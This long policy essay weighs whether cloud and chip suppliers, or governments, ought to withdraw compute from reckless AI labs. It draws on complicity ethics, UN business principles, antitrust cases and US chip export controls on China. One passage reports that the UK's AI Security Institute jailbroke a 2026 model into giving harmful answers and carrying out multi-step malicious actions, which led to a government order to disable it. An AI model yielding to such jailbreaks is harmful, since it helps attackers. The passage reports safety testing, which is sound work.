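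Musk's remark about reclaiming compute from an AI that harms humanity was a threat of this kind, but it was too vague for labs to know what they would have to stop doing to avoid a cut-off.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

A supplier may think that withdrawing would bring none of these benefits, and expect another company to have the lab running at full size again within weeks, much as Parler's users drifted to Gab and Unit 8200's recordings reportedly went to Amazon's cloud. It may then conclude that it might as well keep the business. Arms exporters reason the same way. According to the political theorist James Christensen in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary, defended sales to oppressive governments with a similar argument.

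The classic discussion is the philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because someone else would take it if he refused. Glover pointed out that if this is a good excuse, it is hard to think of any wrong it would not excuse, since there is always someone else willing to work even as a hired killer.

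Glover separated this excuse from the claim that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every plate, no villager could notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the whole village goes hungry. Glover thought each bandit had done a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that provides a fifth of a lab's compute can't excuse itself by saying that a fifth is harmless.

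This does not answer the scientist, because the harm would be just as large if he refused. Glover also thought it didn't help to ask "What if everyone did that?" Once the question includes all the relevant facts, it becomes what would happen if every supplier served a lab that another supplier would otherwise have served, and the answer is still that nothing would change.

Glover looked instead for side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses can do more useful research, may influence colleagues, and can campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Glover thought people especially underrate what he called spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. For example, when some people abandon a currency, others lose confidence and abandon it too. He wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures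 are less".

A hyperscaler's refusal would have far bigger side effects than one scientist's. Glover noted that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell might matter enormously, while most people attract no such attention. Amazon is closer to Russell's position. If it dropped a frontier lab, every other cloud company would hear about it and have to decide whether to serve the lab if asked. A small cloud company's refusal might go unnoticed.

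Where side effects don't give enough reason to refuse, Glover accepted the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. He rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a passage in the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. Someone who acts on that principle avoids taking part in a wrong, but may leave other people worse off. If a lab's chips would go to a riskier lab, withdrawing them would put the public at greater risk.

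The philosopher Bernard Williams had more sympathy for people who refuse. In his best-known example, soldiers are about to shoot 20 prisoners, but offer to free 19 if a visitor shoots the other one. Williams thought it was not obvious that the visitor should accept, though he did not claim that the visitor should refuse. He thought it mattered who did the killing, and that a person loses his integrity if he treats his own revulsion as just one more disadvantage to weigh.

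That argument is weaker for a company than for a person, since a company like Amazon doesn't feel revulsion. An engineer there who did could have good reason to refuse to work on a lab's cluster, even if the company had good reason to keep it running.

### When the replacement would be worse

Sometimes a supplier can argue that it should stay because its replacement would do more harm. The Canadian oil company Talisman came under heavy pressure to leave Sudan, where the government was using oil money to fight a civil war. Talisman sold its stake to an Indian state company that human rights groups found much harder to influence.

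In *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, Christensen tested this argument on British arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. British ministers said the sales gave them influence over how the Saudis fought. Christensen agreed that such an argument can work. For example, if a man is about to fire into a crowd to stop a terrorist and will use whichever gun he is given first, someone who gives him an accurate gun before anyone can give him a worse one may well save bystanders.

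But he put the burden of proof on the seller, because it is arming someone who uses the weapons unjustly. If the seller does not know who would replace it, it has to do more good with its influence to be reasonably sure of improving on the replacement. It also has to make up for the harm its own sales do. The customer may have chosen this seller for its low prices, in which case a replacement would provide fewer weapons for the same money. By staying, the seller also gives up the chance to persuade other countries to stop selling. Even if some countries never stopped, having fewer sellers tends to raise the price.

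Sellers may also depend on each other. When Germany stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, British politicians complained that the British company BAE could not deliver jets it built jointly with German firms. Compute suppliers are similarly dependent on each other, because a lab that loses a powered building cannot use the chips it planned to put there until it finds another building.

Christensen also argued that selling weapons to a brutal government emboldens it, and that a second seller's offer emboldens it further. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2022) makes a similar point about the harm a sale does through what it expresses. Such harms add up, so a replacement seller does not cancel out the first seller's part in them. If AWS kept serving a lab that had deliberately skipped its safety tests, other labs would learn that they could skip tests without penalty. An offer from Google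 to serve the lab too would reinforce that lesson.

Christensen concluded that Britain had not done enough good with its influence to justify the sales. A cloud company could make a better case if it protected a lab's models from theft much more carefully than its likely replacement would. That case would be weaker if the replacement was another hyperscaler. Either way, the company should be able to name a safer choice the lab made because of it. Christensen also thought that a seller who gains influence has to keep using it for as long as the burden is reasonable, so one extra safety test would not justify supplying the lab indefinitely.

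Saudi aircraft had already hit markets, schools and hospitals, so Christensen could presume that arming them was wrong. But renting computers to an AI lab is normally a decent business, and the supplier has to justify continuing only once it has good evidence that the lab is taking serious risks with other people's lives.

### Complicity

A supplier might owe it to people to stop serving a lab even if leaving changed nothing. One possible reason is complicity, which philosopher Robert Goodin and physician Chiara Lepora define in *On complicity and compromise* (2017) as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution must be causal, or at least potentially causal.

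In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) treat replaceability as relevant but not as a full excuse. They consider four marksmen whose bullets hit a man's heart at the same moment. Each could say that the other three would have killed him anyway, but any one shot could have been decisive if the other guns had jammed. Lepora and Goodin therefore judge a contribution by what people could expect beforehand. They list the ways the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and ask in what share of them the contribution would be necessary. They call this share the contribution's centrality.

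Suppose a cloud company thinks that a lab it dropped would have an 80% chance of finding enough compute elsewhere to train a dangerous model on schedule. By that estimate, there is a 20% chance that the lab needs the company's service to stay on schedule. The company therefore still contributes to the risk, even though the lab could probably replace it.

*Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation* (Brock 2016) quotes a formula for how much blame a contributor deserves. It depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for its own act, how much it contributes, and how far it shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A small contribution to an enormous wrong can still deserve serious blame, as in the example of a postman who merely delivered the Nazis' mail. By that standard, a cloud company that helped cause a pandemic could not excuse itself because its part was small.

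Other parts of the theory would reduce a supplier's blame:

- Knowledge: contributors are complicit only if they know, or should know, that they are helping. A cloud company could often plead ignorance, but not so easily after the lab had published a list of its own accidents.
- Distance: many decisions by other people come between renting out a chip and a disaster, and each makes the disaster less certain. But some of those decisions cannot be reversed. If a lab publishes a model's weights, nobody can get them back.
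- Purpose: the supplier wants rent, not a catastrophe.

Lepora and Goodin describe wrongs that somebody plans, such as a robbery, so the theory doesn't perfectly fit a lab that does not want a catastrophe either. The lab's wrong would be recklessness, meaning that it imposed an unreasonable risk on people who had not agreed to it. If the risk was reasonable, the supplier would have no wrong to be complicit in.

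Suppliers that tailor their services to a customer may be joint wrongdoers rather than just contributors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* applies the theory to consultants who customise and install a biometric database that an oppressive regime uses to track innocent people, and puts them in this category. Microsoft's work for Unit 8200 came close to this kind of involvement. Its engineers built the unit a separate area of Azure, and IHRB repeats an allegation in The Guardian that the company gave Israeli intelligence units about 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war. A cloud company that designs a cluster around one lab's training run is likewise more deeply involved than one that rents out standard machines.

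A supplier that cut off a reckless AI lab would still be complicit if it rented the same chips to another lab that was equally reckless. A supplier that withdrew to avoid complicity would therefore have to check the next customer just as carefully, or leave the chips idle.

Complicity can also be the right choice. Oskar Schindler made armaments for the Nazis and, by employing more than 1,200 Jewish workers, saved them from deportation. So complicity is a reason for a supplier to leave, but other reasons can outweigh it. If leaving would make no difference to the danger, complicity may well be reason enough to leave. But if the chips would go to a riskier lab, it is hard to see why avoiding complicity should matter more than the lives of the people whom the supplier's withdrawal would put in greater danger.

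### The UN standard on ending a relationship

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights give companies more practical guidance. They are not legally binding, but IHRB used them to assess Microsoft's treatment of Unit 8200. Principle 19 covers what a company should do about harm connected with its business, and the official commentary explains when the company should consider ending the relationship.

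Under the commentary, a company that contributes to a harm should stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains. Leverage here means the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. The commentary treats a company differently if it has not contributed but has a link to the harm through its products or services. This company has to consider four things:

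- how much leverage it has
- how crucial the relationship is to it
- how severe the abuse is
- whether ending the relationship would itself harm people's rights

A company that has leverage should use it. One that lacks leverage should try to gain it, for example by offering incentives or working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship.

Under the commentary, whether a supplier should consider leaving does not depend on whether the customer could find a replacement. A supplier that is easy to replace usually has little leverage, and lack of leverage is a reason to consider leaving. The availability of another supplier therefore counts in favour of leaving, though suppliers normally cite it as a reason to stay. But the company must also consider the harm its departure might do, which would arguably include moving the chips to a more reckless lab or shutting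 down a model that hospitals relied on.

A relationship may be crucial if it provides something essential to the company's business that the company could not reasonably get elsewhere. This definition fits a buyer that depends on a single factory better than a cloud company that depends on a large customer. Amazon's cloud business existed long before Anthropic did, and Amazon could sell the capacity to others. Amazon would find it harder to replace Claude as a product it sells to its own customers, although other labs make competing models. Even if the relationship is crucial, under the commentary the company should look for change more quickly when the abuse is more severe. A company that stays has to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and has to accept any legal, financial or reputational consequences.

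### A harm that has not happened yet

The principles cover potential harms as well as actual ones, so a supplier can't ignore a lab's dangerous training run just because it hasn't hurt anyone yet. Under Principle 24, companies that can't deal with every harm at once should start with those that are most severe, or that delay would make impossible to remedy. An engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a powerful model would meet both criteria.

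But the principles set no minimum probability. A 1% chance of killing a million people means 10,000 expected deaths, which is far worse than most of the abuses that companies deal with under the UN standard. A one-in-a-million chance means one expected death. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, and a supplier's experts might disagree by a factor of a hundred. The commentary recommends independent expert advice in complex cases, which would be particularly useful here because the supplier profits from the lab or competes with it, and often does both.

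The advice on leaving is also easier to follow when the abuse is already happening, because the company can check whether it stops. Microsoft could at least check whether Unit 8200 was still paying for storage in the Netherlands. A supplier worried about a catastrophe that has not happened would have to judge the lab by its precautions, such as whether it had isolated its test systems, run the safety tests it promised and reported its accidents. The supplier could ask for these precautions by a fixed date and treat a refusal as evidence that it had no leverage over the lab.

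The supplier would also need less evidence to pause a training run than to terminate the contract. If it paused one run for a month and turned out to be wrong, the lab would lose time and money, but the supplier could compensate it. The chips would still be reserved for the lab, so no rival would get them. Terminating the contract would do more lasting damage and release the chips to other labs, so the supplier should first have much stronger evidence, including evidence about where the chips would go.

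## Would withdrawal by many suppliers, or by law, work better?

A lab that loses one supplier can turn to the others, so a cut-off would hurt it far more if every supplier took part. Parler came back online when a single company agreed to host it. Suppliers of AI compute would find it harder to keep up a joint cut-off than Parler's suppliers did, because one that kept serving the lab could earn billions of dollars from the business the others gave up.

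### Why each supplier waits for the others

Suppose two cloud companies serve a lab, and each makes a profit of $10 billion a year from it. If one leaves, the lab moves part of its work to the other, which then earns $5 billion more. The lab has to give up a dangerous project only if both leave, and each company values that result at B billion dollars. Compared with both staying, the first company's gain or loss in billions is:

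| | Second company stays | Second company leaves |
|---|---|---|
| First company stays | 0 | +5 |
| First company leaves | −10 | B − 10 |

If the second company stays, the first loses $10 billion by leaving and stops nothing. If the second leaves, the first is better off leaving too only if B is more than 15. With B at 20, each company would leave if it were sure the other would, but neither wants to leave first. With B at 12, both would be better off if both left than if both stayed, but each would do even better by staying while the other left. A promise to leave would not be enough in that case, because each company would have a reason to break it.

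B is probably small, since a supplier would bear little of the harm from a disaster. A law could make up for that. If the government imposed a fine of more than $15 billion on any company that kept serving the lab, both companies would do better by leaving, even if they did not care about the danger.

The more suppliers there are, the less likely they are to all refuse a lab. If each of six suppliers had an 80% chance of refusing and decided independently, the chance that all six refused would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Real suppliers watch each other, so the chance could be higher. Even if one supplier stays, it can't undo the whole withdrawal unless it has enough machines. If Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all dropped Anthropic, a small cloud company that still served it could replace only a little of the lost computing power.

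### Nvidia's approved customers

A refusal by one company at a chokepoint in the supply chain could take the place of refusals by many. If TSMC refused to make chips for a lab's suppliers, few cloud companies further down the chain could get around it. But a chip manufacturer or designer normally loses control of a chip after selling it, so it would need some way to decide who could use the chip afterwards.

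Nvidia reportedly tried something like this on 1 July 2026, when it launched a financing programme for smaller cloud companies that could not borrow enough to buy its chips. Nvidia promised to rent any capacity they failed to sell, in return for a share of what the chips earned. The first two partners, Sharon AI and Firmus, signed up for as many as 210,000 chips between them, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026).

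In late August, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some of these companies to rent the chips only to customers it approved. It also preferred that they serve several smaller AI firms rather than one big one. Some cloud companies objected that they should be free to choose their own customers, according to The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026). Nvidia employees also worried about antitrust law, and the Journal said the company had paused some deals.

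Nvidia replied that the programme "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* treated this as a denial of the pause, but the statement did not address the condition about approved customers. No regulator had opened an inquiry by then.

None of these reports suggests that Nvidia was thinking about safety. It probably wanted more customers and less dependence on a few big ones. Still, a chip designer could use the same kind of clause to stop a reckless lab from using its chips, without having to persuade each cloud company separately.

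The clause would have barely affected a frontier lab, though. It applied to cloud companies that needed Nvidia's credit, and the hyperscalers buy their chips outright. Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, which Nvidia does not control. Nvidia also has its own reasons to keep the labs in business. The American Bazaar reports that Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion to help OpenAI lease computing infrastructure, so Nvidia might have to cover the rent if a cut-off left OpenAI unable to pay.

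### What competitors may not agree to do

Cloud companies could try to solve the coordination problem by agreeing to withdraw together. Lawyers call this a group boycott, and in the United States it could break the Sherman Act, the antitrust law that Parler accused Amazon of violating.

A good motive doesn't make a boycott legal. In the 1930s, American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that also sold copies of their designs. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was too, because the designers were acting as a private government with its own courts. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public and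 said that such arguments belonged in Congress. Cloud companies that agreed to cut off a lab's computing power because the AI race had become dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), courts are most likely to condemn a joint refusal automatically when the participating companies control something a competitor needs and have no plausible argument that their agreement helps competition. Otherwise, courts weigh the agreement's effects. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic and control much of the compute it needs, so an agreement among them to cut it off would be at serious legal risk. Data-centre landlords with no AI models of their own would have a better chance of defending such an agreement. No court is known to have ruled on a joint refusal to supply an AI lab.

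Suppliers have several ways to act without making such an agreement:

- **Deciding separately.** A company can generally choose its own customers, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). Amazon may announce that it is dropping a lab and explain why, and Google may read the announcement and do the same. But if Amazon's managers first ask Google's whether they would follow, a court could treat the reply as an agreement.
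- **Using a published standard.** An independent body could set safety tests for labs through an open process, and each supplier could decide for itself whether to require them. An agreement to refuse everyone who failed would be riskier. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), gas companies allegedly would not supply gas for a burner that their association had not approved, and the Court allowed the burner's maker to sue.
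- **Following a legal order.** A supplier that obeys a valid order has not agreed on anything with its competitors. Companies may also lobby together for such an order. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can even sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims.

Separate decisions are the easiest of these to make, but they leave each company unsure whether the others will follow. When B is 20, only that uncertainty keeps both companies from leaving. Talking to each other would therefore help them most, but the law forbids it unless the government arranges the conversation.

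A condition set by Nvidia alone would be a different kind of case, because a seller that restricts whom its buyers can sell to is not conspiring with its competitors. Courts usually weigh the effects of such restrictions. They would examine Nvidia's more closely because of its large market share, which may be why its staff were nervous.

### The rules on chips for China

The US government's effort to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies is the largest attempt so far to deny anyone compute. The government began it in October 2022 and has tightened it several times since. It requires licences, so every American supplier faces the same rule at the same time.

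The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describe the main changes. Together with the older controls, the position in late 2026 is:

- The US does not allow sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, although it has been willing to license Nvidia's older H200.
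- A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the US if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to firms with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence too, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the exporter files reports.
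- Chip manufacturers must presume that many advanced chips are restricted AI chips, and designers in restricted countries now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

The rule measures compute by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit for a data centre is 12 million, equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips at about 15,800 each, or about 330 of the newer B200 chips at about 36,000 each. Frontier labs train on tens of thousands of chips or more.

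A cloud company can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several connected sites, because the rule counts those sites together. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". The US government can't easily switch off a machine in Malaysia, but it can block exports of new ones to its owner. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, are exempt.

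### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Chinese companies have found three main ways to get compute despite the controls. One is smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count the chips directly.

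The US suspects Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). This did not remove the chips Megaspeed already had, and in November 2026 it was still described as providing compute to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

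Renting chips was easier than smuggling them, and it was legal until November 2026. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) lists several cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese cloud company, about 45 times the new limit. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

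China also makes its own chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The processor was well beyond the level the US controls were supposed to allow. But making such chips in large numbers is difficult. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That is fewer than the roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips in the single data centre that SpaceX leased to Anthropic in 2026.

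These workarounds amount to displacement on a national scale. When the US restricted the sale of chips, Chinese companies rented them, and the government took four years to restrict renting. The new rule still does not seem to prevent a Chinese company from renting a machine inside the United States, because current law does not treat that as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department power over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the Senate has not.

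### When sellers go further than the law

Private suppliers have recently become stricter than the rules require. In early November, Nvidia was telling its data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to companies from outside China, according to a Financial Times report covered in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). A week after the new rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips were refusing to supply any cloud company that planned to rent even part of the capacity to Chinese firms, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

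The sellers may have acted separately, since each had good reason to fear a penalty. A seller can't easily check who will rent compute from a customer in Malaysia, or how much, and refusing all Chinese business is simpler than counting chips. A law can therefore produce something close to a joint refusal without any agreement among suppliers. It can also lead them to refuse customers the government never meant to stop, such as a Chinese company that wants 50 chips.

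Owners quickly put thousands of B300s up for sale after the rule took effect, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. Asian data centres began looking for American customers, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. Meanwhile, the black-market price of a rack of B300s had reached $2.8 million by early November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The rental and purchase prices aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the chips were getting scarcer for Chinese buyers and more plentiful for everyone else.

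This mostly suits the US government, which wants American companies to have more compute than Chinese ones. But a supplier worried about dangerous AI would face the displacement problem again, because some of the chips may end up with other frontier labs. So although the controls are a good test of whether a government can deny compute, they provide little evidence about whether doing so makes the world safer.

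### Have the controls held Chinese labs back?

Chinese developers have felt the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the US had about 75% of the computing power in the world's known AI clusters and China about 15%, though its data covered only a minority of the world's total. In early 2026, it estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023.

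Supporters of the controls see such a lag as a success. They also think closing the rental route would slow Chinese AI further and give Washington more leverage when it offers to license chips such as the H200. In their view, it made little sense to stop a company from buying a chip while letting it use the same chip over the internet.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* is more critical of the rules issued between 2022 and 2024. It argues that officials underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips, and that they relied too heavily on limiting how fast chips could exchange data. Manufacturers could get around that limit by understating a chip's speed or making it adjustable. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay within the 2022 limits.

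Other critics think the controls will backfire in the long run. China has told its technology companies to use more domestic chips, and it responded to an expansion of US controls in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. Tan adds that the US can use a ban on cloud access only once. Using it early would gain a little time but give up a threat that the US might need more later. The US may also lose a chance to watch Chinese developers, because its intelligence agencies can legally collect information about foreigners from American cloud companies.

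The seven-month gap can't settle this argument, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese labs would have been with unlimited chips. They might have caught up, or they might still have trailed for lack of money or experience. Policy has also been inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that selling H200s to China gives it high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and so helps it build better models. Still, the evidence suggests that a large, well-funded developer can stay within a year of the frontier even when the most important suppliers withhold their best products.

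An American lab cut off by law, by contrast, could not count on a government to build it a chip industry or help it smuggle hardware. But it would already have the best chips in its possession, or at least in its suppliers' buildings, and would start from a leading position.

### Making cloud companies check their customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposed a more precise tool than chip controls. Banks have to know their customers and report suspicious dealings. The paper called for the US to require the same of cloud companies, but only for customers who rented enough compute to train a frontier model. The government would set that threshold with the industry and adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers, and the government could have a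 customer's access suspended at any time.

Heim and his colleagues extended the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which proposes that cloud companies protect models from theft, keep records, verify what large customers tell them, and enforce the rules by limiting or shutting off access. A regulator would decide what counted as a violation, so a cloud company would no longer have to judge a competitor's safety by itself. The lab could not escape by moving to another American cloud, because that company would have the same duty.

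The proposals have had a mixed history:

- In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked one of the orders behind it a year later.
- Later in 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made operators of large clusters identify the customers who could train a frontier model, and be able to shut them off. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
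- The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.
- The November 2026 rule makes overseas data centres, chip exporters and foreign manufacturers check who owns and controls their customers.

The law now requires customer checks, but their purpose is to find Chinese companies. None of these rules requires AWS to ask whether an American lab has run its safety tests.

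Even checking ownership is hard. Tan notes that customers can hide behind shell companies, disguise their location, or spread a training run over several providers. The Commerce Department already struggles to police physical exports, so cloud companies would have to do most of the work. Tan suggests starting with customers already on US blacklists and auditing others only when they rent more than a certain amount. Frontier labs would be easier to find, since there are few of them and their suppliers know who they are. The hard part would be deciding when a lab had become dangerous, because a cloud company's records rarely show that.

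### How fast a government can act

In June 2026, the US government took two frontier models out of use within days. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Soon afterwards, according to the White House adviser David Sacks, officials asked Dario Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and he declined. By 12 June, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no practical way to separate users by nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the order and the dispute that led to it.

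Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said they had misunderstood, and that the evidence it had heard concerned a narrow technique. But the UK's AI Security Institute had reported on launch day that it got harmful answers out of Fable 5 within a few hours and, after two more days of work, could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. The government lifted the order on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day.

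Amazon, one of Anthropic's suppliers and investors, may have played a part. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it. If the report is right, a supplier took a safety concern to the government and did not have to turn off any machines, give up revenue or defend its own decision in court. Amazon also learned of the danger by using the model as a customer, and would probably never have found it in its records as a cloud provider.

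The order restricted who could use two models but took no compute from Anthropic, which could presumably have kept training other models on the same machines. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls, which normally concern what foreigners receive. Those controls might not let the government stop an American lab from training a model in the United States with American staff. A fast order to withdraw compute from American labs would probably need another legal basis.

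Still, the order shows that a government can move very quickly when it has to deal with only one company, which can comply by changing its own settings. Closing the Chinese rental route took four years because it involved thousands of chips in other countries, a divided administration and a rival power that could retaliate. Cutting off a frontier lab's compute would be closer to the June case, since the government would have to order perhaps five or six American companies to act.

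### Who would control the switch?

A government that could cut off any lab within three days would have enormous power over an industry that more and more people depend on. It might use that power against a lab it disliked, as Hegseth tried to do when Anthropic kept two limits on military use. Trump suggested in November that Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and a government could also protect a favoured lab for similar reasons.

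Leaving the decision to companies does not remove this problem. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have interests to protect, and voters can't remove their managers. A government at least has to give legal reasons that a court can examine, as two courts did after Hegseth's order. But court review would help only if the law set a clear test. A power to act against any lab that threatens "national security" would be hard to challenge, and the D.C. Circuit's deference to the Pentagon suggests that judges might not examine its use closely.

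Legislators could make abuse harder by limiting the power to a short pause and requiring published evidence and a judge's approval for any extension. They could also make the order cover any compute that competitors might otherwise take over from the lab, so that officials could not use it to give one company's chips to another. These limits would slow the government down a little, but a pause of a few weeks could still take effect immediately if a judge reviewed it afterwards.

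Foreign governments and customers would have reason to worry about any such power. Martindale (2026) reports in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that the June order applied to allies as well as enemies, and that it alarmed European and Canadian leaders. A hospital in Toronto that used Fable 5 would have lost it overnight because of a dispute in Washington. Tan warns that strict checks could push data centres in Southeast Asia towards Chinese chips, although China has few to sell them for now. If the US cuts customers off more often, they will pay more for suppliers outside its reach, and it will have less leverage the next time.

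Labs would react the same way, by owning more of their supply. That would protect a lab from a cloud company that got worried and cut it off, but it would offer less protection from the law, because a government can give orders to the lab as easily as to its cloud provider. To escape a US order, a lab would have to move its machines and probably its staff abroad, and it would still need chips that American companies design and that TSMC makes under American export rules.
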